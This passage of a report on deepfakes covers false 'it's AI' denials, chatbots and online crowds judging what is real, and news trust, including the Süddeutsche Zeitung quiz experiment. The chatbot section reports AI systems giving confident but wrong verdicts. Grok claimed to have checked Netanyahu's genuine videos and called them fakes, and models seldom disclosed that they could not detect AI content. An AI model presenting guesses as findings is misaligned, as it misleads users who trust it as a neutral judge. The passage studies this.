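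The sample also cannot show whether Ardol gained anything by lying. In the American experiments, a successful denial changed the answers of roughly one participant in ten. A similar shift among Ardol's readers who did not comment would not appear in a collection of hostile comments, and there is no comparable post in which he admitted the recording was genuine or did not mention it. The 91.4% does show that his claim failed to win over the people who argued about it most visibly.

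Another false claim in Sudan was much more successful. Early in the war, which began in April 2023, supporters of the army said that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that any footage of him alive was AI-generated. Detection tools did not support the claim about the footage. In a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, only 53% of the 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he was dead believed it was real. The rest rejected it or were unsure. Rumours at the time also involved a twin, a lookalike and a humanoid robot, so AI may not explain all of this doubt.

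Many of the people judging the footage of Hemedti did not welcome it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* reports that some saw his death as a deserved punishment, and others hoped it would end the war. Ardol was asking people to excuse someone many of them already disliked. In both cases, people tended to side with the claim that suited them, as they did when judging political headlines.

Hemedti's case also shows that someone can benefit from a false denial without appearing in the recording, since it was his enemies who dismissed the evidence that he was alive. Schiff and colleagues describe a similar case in Gabon, where a claim that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup. The stakes in these cases went beyond reputation to whether a commander was alive and whether a president could govern.

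### When the claim may be true

Some claims that images are fake are honest, but outsiders often cannot tell which ones at the time. In October 2026, protests in France over the cost of living led to rioting and looting. US President Donald Trump blamed Muslim migrants without evidence and urged French President Emmanuel Macron to close the country's borders. Speaking in Qatar on 21 October, Macron replied that foreign actors had manipulated information about the riots. According to ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), he said, "We've seen AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France." He did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were fake.

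Later reports support part of this. *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* (Theodosiou, 2026) examines a widely shared picture that supposedly showed a couple stripped to their underwear after a robbery during the unrest. AI detection tools indicated that it was synthetic. In November an EU report found that a covert Russian network had exploited the riots. The Straits Times (2026), in *Covert Russian network exploited French riots on social media, EU report says*, describes videos from the network that imitated Western news outlets. Some falsely claimed that migrants had raped protesters or that terrorist attacks were imminent.

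So at least one fake image of the riots was circulating, along with false videos from abroad. Neither report shows which images Macron meant. He may have seen the picture of the couple or other fakes, or he may have mistaken something genuine for a fake. He did not deny that the riots had happened, and nothing in these reports shows that he called a real image fake. The case therefore cannot count as an example of the liar's dividend, although Macron had a political interest in discrediting what people were sharing about the riots.

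His remark still shows why vague claims are useful to anyone who does want to lie. Fact-checkers can examine a specific picture, but they cannot refute a claim that some unspecified images are fake, because during a major riot some almost certainly are. Viewers can then apply the claim to any footage they would rather not believe, including real footage. To warn the public without creating that excuse, a leader would have to say which images are fake.

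### What a liar risks

In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues also had some participants read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim immediately after the claim. The false claim alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, a gain of borderline statistical significance. When the fact-check followed, support was about the same as for a politician who had not responded.

The researchers take some hope from this. But the lies had gained the politicians little before the fact-check, so the test is weak evidence of whether it would work against a more persuasive lie. The politicians whose lies were exposed also ended up no worse off than those who had stayed silent. If that held in real life, a politician could lie with some chance of a benefit and no risk of a loss. Real exposure may do more damage, because journalists and rivals can repeat the story for weeks.

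Fact-checks are also slower in practice and may not reach the people who heard the denial. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* cites fact-checkers in Sudan who said their reports reach far fewer people than the fakes do. People also accuse them of bias when they dislike a verdict. This is a particular problem when a denial has worked by rallying supporters, who may see the fact-checker as another enemy.

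A false denial is easier to defeat when the evidence does not depend on one recording. Video helped defeat denials in most of the American tests. Ardol's recording had several speakers, local slang and inside jokes, and commenters compared it with what they already knew about him. Other recordings of the same event, named witnesses and documents would make it harder to keep claiming fakery, because the liar would have to explain each one away. A short, anonymous audio clip of one person gives the liar much less to explain. Schiff and colleagues did not test audio without pictures, so their results don't show whether it is as easy to deny as a written report.

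How often people lie in this way also affects how far listeners should believe a denial. Suppose that a share q of damaging recordings is fake, that everyone shown in a fake denies it, and that a share s of the people shown in genuine recordings falsely call them fake. The chance that a recording is fake, given that the person in it says so, is

q / (q + (1 − q)s)

The table applies this to 200 damaging recordings.

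| Fakes among the 200 | One in ten guilty people lies | Half of guilty people lie | All guilty people lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (5%) | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 60 (30%) | 81% | 46% | 30% |

If 10 of the recordings are fake and one in ten of the 190 guilty people lies, listeners hear 10 honest denials and 19 false ones. A denial is then true about a third of the time, which is enough to create real doubt. If half of the guilty lie, there are 95 false denials, and only about one in ten denials is true. If all of them lie, listeners learn nothing from a denial that they didn't already know from how common fakes are.

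An abundance of fakes makes it easier to believe a politician who says real evidence is fake, but overusing that excuse makes it less believable. The first politicians to try it should therefore gain the most. Grohmann and colleagues ask whether repeated claims would eventually stop working and start to harm the person who makes them. Neither their experiment nor those of Schiff and colleagues lasted long enough to find out. Many listeners will also judge the claim by whether they like the politician, not by how often politicians lie.

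If people do stop believing the excuse, innocent people will be harmed too. In the example where 10 of the 200 recordings are fake and half of the guilty lie, the 10 victims of deepfakes make the same denial as the 95 liars. A listener who relied on the denial alone would be justified in disbelieving all 105 people.

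## Chatbots and online crowds as judges of what is real

People who doubt a post can now ask a chatbot or a crowd about it. On X (formerly Twitter), users tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, under a post and ask "is this true?" In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Volunteers on X also write short corrections, called Community Notes, which appear under a post if enough other volunteers rate them helpful.

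A correct answer from a chatbot or an online crowd can reduce credulity or misplaced doubt. A wrong answer does the opposite, and people may trust it more than a stranger's guess because it seems to come from a neutral judge. In March 2026, Grok and Community Notes both described genuine videos of a living prime minister as fake.

### Netanyahu's six fingers

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces what followed day by day. On 9 March, social media users claimed that Iranian missiles had killed the brother of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. Soon they were saying that Netanyahu was dead too. Some pointed to real events that proved nothing, such as his absence from a military cabinet meeting. Others shared fabrications, such as a video posted on 11 March in which a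 man who looked like Netanyahu lay on a heap of rubble while a worker near him vanished.

Netanyahu gave a press conference by video on 12 March. A low-resolution frame in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers soon spread. Chowdhury (2026) summarizes the accompanying reasoning in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*: six fingers meant AI had made the video, and an AI video meant Netanyahu was dead. The fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact quickly showed that the extra finger was the bulge of his palm below the little finger.

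Grok nevertheless told users on 13 March that it had checked the image and that the six fingers were "a classic AI artifact". It was repeating a mistake that people were already making, but presented it as a finding. They were applying a lesson about older fakes to a blurry picture of a real hand. Extra fingers were a poor clue anyway, because newer image generators have largely stopped producing them, as Chopra (2026) notes in *What's real anymore?*

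On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café near Jerusalem, in which he ordered coffee, joked about the rumours and held up both hands. Viewers raised new objections, saying that the coffee did not move enough, a pocket seemed to jump, and a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Grok labelled this video a deepfake too, and Chowdhury reports that Community Notes repeated some of the unfounded observations. Users also shared a result from Hive, a commercial AI detector, which gave a 96.9% probability that the clip was AI-generated, though results from other detectors contradicted this.

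The next day Netanyahu posted a video of himself greeting people outdoors. His ring seemed to disappear from his finger in some frames, probably because of video compression, and a Community Note cited this as evidence that the footage was fake. After he appeared in another video with the US ambassador on 17 March, people compared the shape of his ears with those in older pictures.

Chowdhury's outlet, the Indian fact-checker BOOM, sent the café video to the human rights organisation WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams of experts. The teams used tools that look for face swaps, mismatched lip movements and unnatural motion, and none found significant evidence of AI manipulation. Some tools flagged odd pixels around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They thought a phone's portrait mode had probably blurred the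 background.

Simpler evidence supported the same conclusion. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and Tuquero found that the café's interior matched a video from September 2025. Two researchers at Northwestern University analyzed the videos with mixed results, but they could read the date on the screen, which was in 2026.

### Doubting the real and believing the false

Anyone who accepted the six-fingers argument made both errors, because they had to reject a genuine video to believe a false story. Even if the video had been a deepfake, it would not have shown that Netanyahu was dead, since a government might fake a video for other reasons. Believing he was dead also gave people a reason to reject later footage of him, as had happened with footage of Hemedti in Sudan.

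The people spreading the rumour were much less strict with evidence that supported it. On 13 March an account called "The Kremlin" posted what looked like a screenshot of a statement from Netanyahu's office, saying that his status was unconfirmed and that efforts to contact him were under way. Other users shared it, although only one copy of the screenshot existed and the office's real account had posted no such statement.

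Some doubt was reasonable at first, because a country at war has a motive to hide its leader's death and good fake videos were easy to make. But doubt should shrink as independent evidence arrives, and here it did not. Tal Hagin, an analyst who teaches media literacy, told Chowdhury that when people learned that one piece of their evidence was wrong, they moved on to the next without reconsidering their conclusion.

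None of this shows how many people were persuaded. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, according to a monitoring tool that Tuquero used. That total can include jokes, denials and many posts from one account. A post about the fingers drew nearly five million views, but people can view a post without believing it. People who thought the video was obviously real also had little reason to comment.

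Grok also got things right in the same war. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's own Persian-language fact-checking service, 560 times in 17 languages between the start of the war and the ceasefire on 8 April. Many of these replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, where people had claimed that genuine footage came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh had traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeated its findings. ASL19 counted mentions and did not measure how often Grok was right, so the two cases show only that Grok could both spread false doubt and correct it.

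### How chatbots err on pictures and video

We can't calculate an error rate from a handful of incidents. In June and July 2026, Kim and colleagues gave 19 AI models the same portrait test they had already given to people, which used 66 real photographs and 132 AI versions of them. The best models in June only matched adults in their twenties and thirties. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties.

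The table shows both kinds of error for four of the models and for the human participants. The last column applies those error rates to a feed in which 5% of pictures are fake.

| | Real photos called AI | AI images called real | Share of "AI" verdicts that would be wrong if 5% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 13% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23% | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68% | 4% | 93% |
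| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 82% | 61% |
| Adults | 14% | 15% | 76% |

Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, caught every fake, and its d′ of 3.41 was the highest that Kim and colleagues report. But it answered "AI" so readily that, in such a feed, four out of five images it flagged would be real. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick accepted nearly every image as real. So two chatbots can give opposite answers about the same photograph, and a person using one of them has no way of knowing whether it leans toward "AI" or "real".

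The models also gave inconsistent answers. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with different practice pictures, a model changed its answer at least once across six rounds on about a quarter of the images. Part of this variation was random and occurred even when the prompt stayed the same.

Images from newer generators are harder to judge. *Can You Trust What You See?* tested four models on photographs of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as damaged parcels and spoiled food. The test used 200 real photographs and 1,200 AI counterparts from six generators. The models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the images made by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, one of the two strongest generators. The 136 people who took the same test did better on those images, but only about as well as guessing would.

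A "real" verdict from a model with that record gives almost no information. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pictures are fakes from that generator. The model would label all 800 real pictures and about 188 of the fakes as real, so that label would be right 81% of the time. Someone who called every picture real without looking would be right 80% of the time. Asking a second chatbot would help little, because the four models tended to make the same mistakes. People's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models', so there is more reason to combine a person's judgment with a model's.

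Video was no easier for chatbots at the start of the year. For *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) took 20 false videos made with OpenAI's Sora, removed the visible watermark and asked three chatbots about each one twice. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated in 95% of the tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Google's Gemini in 78%, counting refusals to answer as failures. With the watermark left on, the failure rates fell to 30%, 7.5% and zero. The test included no real videos, so it did not measure how often chatbots mistake real videos for AI-generated ones.

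OpenAI told Chomnalez and Marchl that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. ChatGPT mentioned this limitation in only 2.5% of the tests, and the other two chatbots did so not much more often. Chatbots can also produce convincing reasons for a wrong answer. In one example from *SynCred-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged an AI-made picture of a conference room to be a real photograph, with a stated confidence of 0.97. It cited the projector glare, the slight motion blur and the heads of the audience, but a good image generator can produce all of these.

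Specialised detectors involve the same trade-off between the two errors. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) tested five detectors on 15 authentic news photographs connected with the Iran war. The detectors wrongly labelled photographs as AI-generated in 10 of 75 results, and ScamAI produced six of those errors. Sightengine made no such errors but detected only five of 15 photographs that the researchers had drastically altered with AI, for example by adding a missile strike. AI or Not detected all 15 altered photographs and mislabelled one authentic one. Samples of 15 photographs are too small to rank the tools.

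Blachez and colleagues also used AI to brighten the real photographs and blur their backgrounds. Depending on the tool, between 27% and 93% of these lightly edited pictures were classified as AI-generated. That may explain Hive's result for the café video, which seems to have had a filter or a slight edit. A detector can correctly identify that software altered a picture, and its user can still wrongly conclude that the event never happened.

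### How chatbots err on news claims

Chatbots do better when they can look up what others have written. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of six chatbots with web access. Researchers asked 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. Half of the questions assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse than either.

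Here too, the researchers tested only false items. Renault and colleagues made a more balanced comparison, using 100 posts that professional fact-checkers had rated. Grok's public account agreed with a fact-checker on 54.5% of them and Perplexity's on 57.7%, while fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. Part of the chatbots' apparent error is therefore ordinary disagreement about how to rate a claim. In a later version of the study with 188 posts, Grok's agreement rate was within two percentage points of the fact-checkers' own.

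Breaking news is a harder test because there is less to look up. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims just before publishing its own articles on them, and it recorded 39 major errors in five months. In many cases, a chatbot said a fake was real, including a picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. In others, a chatbot gave the wrong location for genuine footage, such as when a fire in Glasgow was described as a missile strike on Tel Aviv. In only one of the listed errors, a chatbot said a real video was AI-generated. The video showed a market fire in the United Arab Emirates in 2020.

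Full Fact does not give the number of correct answers, so its count is not an error rate. Google objected that the trial used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and said its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that the researchers had supplied links to posts instead of the images.

Some chatbot answers improved after Full Fact published its fact-checks. Every chatbot that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture then got it right, but two Gemini models still identified a fake image of the Earth as real. Chatbots therefore depend partly on fact-checkers, and are least reliable in the hours before anyone has checked a claim.

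### What happens to people's own judgement

Several experiments suggest that people act on chatbots' verdicts. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, chatbot fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when they knew that a verdict came from Grok.

People can follow wrong verdicts too. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people political headlines with fact-checks by an AI model. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve participants' overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Participants believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when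 it labeled them uncertain. Today's models are more accurate than the one in this experiment, but people may also be more willing to defer to them.

Another worry is that people who rely on a chatbot will lose the habit of checking for themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested this at the MIT Media Lab in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, and presented the study at a conference in April 2026. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain, and 67 of them completed three sessions over four weeks and passed the attention checks.

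In each session, participants judged four news headlines with pictures, two real and two fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items without help. The chatbot was based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could search the web, and had instructions to persuade participants of the right answer.

Participants' accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average while the chatbot was helping. When they then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from failing to spot more and more of the fake items, so any harm was towards believing too much.

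The 15.3-point decline is weaker evidence of lasting damage than it appears. Participants also judged items at the start of each session, before using the chatbot that day. Their accuracy on these items was 6.8 points lower after four weeks, a drop that was not statistically significant. Lasting damage should have been clear there too. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence may explain part of the larger decline.

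The study also had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so boredom with a repetitive 40-minute session could have produced the same pattern. The 21-point gain is probably too high, because the researchers removed the six of 55 items that their system got wrong. In ordinary use, a persuasive chatbot would sometimes argue for the wrong answer.

Participants whose chatbot asked them guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes afterwards without its help. The researchers examined many correlations and did not assign the questions at random, so the idea that a chatbot's way of talking to people may matter still needs to be tested in an experiment.

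### Whether a crowd does better

Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI work together to judge whether pictures and videos are real or AI-made. Some posters already know the answer and want to test the others. They send the answer privately to a bot, which publishes it after 12 hours along with a score for what the commenters thought. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) compared the answers with the scores for 285 posts, of which 166 were real and 119 AI-made.

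The crowd was right 72.3% of the time. It correctly identified 80% of the AI posts but called 33% of the real ones AI, which gives a d′ of about 1.27 and a c of about −0.20. These commenters leaned towards suspicion, while participants in most of the recent laboratory tests barely leaned either way. People who join a forum about spotting AI may be unusually suspicious, and people who post a real picture as a challenge probably choose one that looks fake.

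Individual commenters who gave reasons were right 66% of the time, so the crowd was only slightly better. The figures come from partly different sets of posts, and commenters could read one another's opinions before giving their own. When Elmas took the majority view among commenters who gave reasons, accuracy was no better, at 64%. It reached 85% on posts with at least four such comments, but there were only 27 of these posts.

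A crowd's main advantage may be that one member can find the original photograph and settle an argument that studying the image cannot. Only 3.9% of the reasoned comments mentioned tracing where a picture came from, while about 70% pointed to something visible, such as odd hands or a strange background. Evidence about the source appeared more often in the bot's summaries of whole discussions, at 20.6%. The café's own pictures of Netanyahu's visit were evidence of this kind, but they did little to persuade people who had already decided that he was dead.

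The forum's members also grew more suspicious over the year. The odds that they would call a real post AI rose by about 16% a month, while their accuracy on AI posts improved at a similar rate and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. In signal detection terms, their threshold for calling a post AI fell, but their ability to tell AI posts from real ones stayed about the same. Elmas cannot tell whether better image generators, a different mix of posts or the members' own habits caused the shift.

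Community Notes reaches far more people than a Reddit forum, but it seldom provides a note by the time someone wants one. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Months later, only 3.3% carried a visible note. Grok typically answered within a minute, whereas the typical visible note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Chopra reports that during the Iran war, an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing had more than 12 million views before a note appeared.

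Grok answers quickly but gives readers little evidence they can check. Only 30% of its answers in the sample named a source or gave a link, and most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches.

Wack and Warren also found that people questioned about as many true posts as false ones. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the questioned posts true. Those ratings aren't established facts, although Perplexity gave the same verdict on more than four-fifths of a sample of the posts Grok rated true. People who question a post don't necessarily disbelieve it, and some tag Grok only to mock the poster. Even so, a system that corrects only falsehoods would leave about half of these questions unanswered.

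Community Notes is such a system. Volunteers may write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X's rules do not allow such notes to appear under the post. X could therefore show a note calling Netanyahu's outdoor video fake, but not one confirming that it was real. Volunteers wrote 2,981 "not misleading" notes on the posts in this sample, and other volunteers rated them helpful more often than notes that criticised a post (60.6% of ratings against 50%).

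## Trust in news and where audiences turn

A person who learns how easily AI can fake a picture might trust all news less, or might rely more on the few sources they already believe. The first reaction would harm a careful newspaper as well as anonymous accounts, while the second could bring the newspaper more readers.

### What people say about the news

The 2026 *Digital News Report*, a yearly study of news audiences by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford, used a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). Only 37% trusted the news, the lowest share since the institute began measuring it in 2015. Trust fell in 29 markets, and in the United States it was 25%. The share of people concerned about what is real and what is fake online rose by four percentage points to 62%.

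Trust in widely used news brands held up better than trust in news generally. People asked about "the news" may think of everything in their feed, including posts from strangers, whereas people asked about a brand are judging a newsroom whose work they know. If people had come to doubt all content equally, trust in brands and in news generally should have fallen by about the same amount.

The institute attributes part of the fall to a shift towards platforms that people trust less. Social media and video networks are now the most widely used way of getting news, ahead of television and of news organisations' own websites and apps. This shift can lower average trust even if nobody thinks worse of any particular source. Suppose 50% of the people who mainly use news organisations' own services trust the news, compared with 25% of those who mainly use social media. If the social media group grows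 from 40% to 52% of the population and trust within each group stays the same, overall trust drops from 40% to 37%.

The institute attributes another part of the fall to a wider distrust of institutions. For example, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that 18% of Americans had at least "quite a bit" of trust in what the federal government told them about inflation, down from 26% in 2024. For information about the environment, the share fell from 21% to 12%. Deepfakes are unlikely to have made people doubt official inflation figures, and the change of president in January 2025 is a more plausible reason.

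### Why these surveys cannot show that AI caused the fall

In the United States, trust in the news media was falling long before generative AI. In the 1970s, between 68% and 72% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they were confident in the media's reporting. Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* puts the share at 53% in 1997, 40% in 2020 and 28% in 2025. Most of the decline came before the release of ChatGPT. AI may have contributed to the decline since then, but so may the causes that were already lowering trust.

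Trust in the media also rose while synthetic content was spreading. A third of Americans trusted the media in Gallup's 2026 poll, and *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes the increase mainly to a sharp rise among Republicans. Their trust rose from 8% in 2025 (Axios, *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum*, 2025) to 22% in 2026, while Democrats' trust barely moved, from 51% to 50% (Fischer, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, 2026). Both parties' supporters lived through the same year of AI progress, so the difference almost certainly has a political cause.

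The causes that the Reuters Institute names may also include some of AI's influence. If people trust social media less partly because it is full of AI videos, then part of the effect of moving to social media is due to AI, but a survey will record only the change in habits. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who already distrust the news may be more likely to say they worry about fakes. A study that followed the same people for several years and recorded how much synthetic content they saw would give better evidence than a comparison of yearly averages.

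### Getting the news from a chatbot

The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people use AI chatbots for news each week, and that this use is growing. Weekly use doesn't show how much they trust the answers, because people regularly use sources they only half believe, such as social media. People who turn to a chatbot because they doubt their feed may get a wrong answer, particularly about breaking news or whether a picture is real.

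There is little sign so far that worry about false news drives people towards AI. Among 637 Americans, Rasul and colleagues found a reluctance to follow AI news as well as traditional news and social media. This is what one would expect if doubt turned into distrust of all news. But the researchers asked about intentions, and people who say they will read a newspaper less may keep reading it out of habit.

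### A picture quiz for newspaper readers

The best evidence on what readers do comes from an experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. The economist Filipe Campante thought of it while reading coverage of deepfakes before the 2024 US election. According to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, he reasoned that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable", and wondered whether people who struggled to tell real from fake would pay more for news they trusted.

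Campante, Durante and colleagues tested this in February and March 2025 (*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, 2026). They emailed SZ subscribers and showed a pop-up to 1% of visitors to the newspaper's website. Of the 17,199 participants, 16,195 (94%) were subscribers.

The researchers randomly gave each person one of two quizzes. The AI quiz showed three pairs of pictures, each with one photograph and one AI-generated image, and asked whether the left, the right, both or neither came from AI. The comparison quiz used the same photographs but replaced each AI image with the real photograph it was based on, and asked which countries the pictures came from. Both quizzes took about four minutes, so the time spent looking at news pictures cannot explain a difference between the groups.

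The AI quiz was very hard, as the researchers intended. People answered correctly 28% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. More than a third got all three questions wrong, and only about 2% got all three right. In the comparison quiz, 88% of answers were correct.

Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how problematic it is that disinformation has become easy to create and spread. The AI quiz raised this concern by 0.31 standard deviations, from about 5.5 to 5.7 points. The rise in points was small because most people already considered the problem extremely serious.

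The AI quiz also lowered trust in all six outlets and platforms the survey covered. The table shows trust on a scale from 0 to 3. ARD and ZDF are Germany's public broadcasters, and *Bild* is a tabloid.

| | Average trust after the comparison quiz | Change due to the AI quiz, in points | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SZ | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.06 |
| ARD and ZDF | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.05 |
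| *Bild* | 0.82 | −0.049 | −0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −0.04 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −0.06 |

The fall in trust in SZ is statistically clear but tiny, equivalent to one reader in fifty rating the newspaper one point lower. Campante and colleagues describe the general fall as about 0.05 standard deviations, but the abstract of an earlier version, by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), gives 0.1. The two figures probably describe the same change. Each person's average rating across the six sources fell by 0.037 points. These averages vary less between people than individual ratings do, so the fall is about 0.09 standard deviations when measured against the spread of the averages.

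### More visits and fewer cancellations

According to Price (2025), in *AI increases misinformation and the value of trusted news*, the researchers could link the survey answers of about 6,000 participants who had agreed to tracking to records of their reading. The AI quiz raised their visits to SZ pages by about 2.5% over the next three days. Readers averaged 4.7 visits a day, so this is about one extra visit a day for every nine readers. The effect then faded and was no longer statistically significant after the fifth day.

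Heavy readers accounted for the increase. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, showed no change. The extra visits did not come through links on social media, and readers did not open more articles about AI. The researchers say political and economic news drove the pattern, but the increase in visits to such news was not statistically significant for the sample as a whole.

The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months after the quiz, subscriber retention was between 1.1 and 1.2 percentage points higher in the AI group. Few SZ subscribers cancel, so this small gain in retention meant a large proportional drop in cancellations. About 4.1% of the comparison group had cancelled, compared with 2.9% of the AI group. Campante and colleagues estimate that a gain of this size would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper, which employs one of them.

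The two groups differ by fewer than 40 cancellations, so the estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with a gain in retention of about 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The timing is also puzzling, because the gap was not statistically significant after two months but had widened by the fifth, well after the difference in visits had faded. The quiz may have influenced people whose subscriptions came up for renewal months later, or the widening may be partly due to chance.

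Campante (2025) registered a plan, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, before the experiment began. The public version lists browsing and subscriptions among the main outcomes but doesn't specify how many days or months the researchers would examine. They could therefore emphasise the periods with the strongest results, although they do report several other periods.

The quiz had no detectable effect on how much readers said they would pay. This counts against the simplest form of Campante's idea, that people who struggle to spot fakes will offer more money for trusted news. Based on their subscriptions, readers do seem to have become less likely to cancel, which is a weaker response.

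A follow-up survey in February 2026, on a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern about misinformation. The estimate was −0.017 standard deviations, with a margin of error that rules out an effect close to the original 0.31. The researchers present this as a longer-run result, so the quiz's effect on attitudes had probably worn off within a year. The survey found no significant effect on trust either, but these respondents gave SZ an average of 2.997 out of 3, which makes them a poor test of whether a short quiz can reduce readers' trust.

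### How demand can rise while trust falls

Campante and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. In it, every outlet's account of events contains some noise, meaning that it strays from the truth by varying amounts. Readers want accurate information, so the noisier an outlet is, the less they want it. AI adds an amount of noise Δ to every outlet, since even a good newsroom may fall for a fake.

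A trustworthy outlet can check pictures and sources before publishing, so AI adds only αΔ to its noise, where α ranges from 0 if the outlet stops every fake to 1 if it stops none. If AI added the same Δ to every outlet's noise, demand for the good outlets would fall, because their advantage would matter less.

Suppose a reader divides their attention between a newspaper with a noise of 1 and a social media feed with a noise of 4, giving each a share proportional to one divided by its noise. This is a common rule for combining unreliable measurements, but other rules would give different numbers. The table shows the result if Δ is 4.

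| | Noise in the newspaper | Noise in the feed | Newspaper's share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.0 | 4 | 80% |
| Newspaper stops no fakes (α = 1) | 5.0 | 8 | 62% |
| Newspaper keeps out half the new noise (α = 0.5) | 3.0 | 8 | 73% |
| Newspaper keeps out most of it (α = 0.1) | 1.4 | 8 | 85% |

Demand for an outlet can grow while trust in it falls. In the last row, the newspaper is less accurate than it was before AI, so the reader is right to trust it a little less. But the feed has become so much worse that the reader is also right to give the newspaper more attention.

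In this example, a newspaper gains attention only if its α is below 0.25, so one that keeps out half of the new noise (α = 0.5) still loses attention. The researchers likewise say that demand grows only for outlets that are "sufficiently" trustworthy. In an extended version of the model, outlets can pay to lower their α. More misinformation then generally leads them to invest more in checking, and the trustworthy ones can charge higher prices and still sell more.

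People may also follow less news overall. If the reader in the last row cut their total news reading by more than about 6%, the newspaper would get less of their time than before AI, despite its larger share. The experiment by Rasul and colleagues suggests that some people would cut back.

The SZ trust scores give the model mixed support. If AI adds less noise to good outlets, trust in them should fall less. Measured in standard deviations, trust in SZ fell about as much as trust in *Bild* or X. But it fell by less than 1% of its starting score, compared with about 12% for X. Neither comparison is entirely fair, because SZ started near the top of the scale and X near the bottom.

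### Beyond one newspaper's subscribers

Most people in the experiment already subscribed to SZ, and their trust in it was near the top of the scale. About half were aged 60 or over. Those who agreed to tracking trusted the newspaper slightly more than participants as a whole. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a worrying lesson about AI need not drive loyal readers away. It is much weaker evidence on whether such a lesson would attract new readers, since only 1,004 participants were not subscribers and light readers did not visit more often.

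These readers also had outlets they trusted, and distinguished sharply between SZ and the public broadcasters on one side and *Bild* and social media on the other. An American who distrusts every major news organisation might respond to the same quiz by giving up on news, or by spending more time with a favourite podcaster. The model assumes that readers know which outlets are accurate. If they are mistaken, they could respond to fear of fakes by returning to a misleading source they trust. Campante and colleagues plan to study how partisanship changes people's reactions.

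SZ ran the quiz, which may have made the newspaper look like an ally against fakes. People who learn about deepfakes by being fooled by one have no particular reason to think of SZ. The comparison quiz was also much easier, so some of the difference between the groups could come from failing a test rather than from thinking about AI. The researchers checked for this within the comparison group, where people who found the quiz hard did not visit SZ more often or keep their subscriptions longer than those who found it easy.

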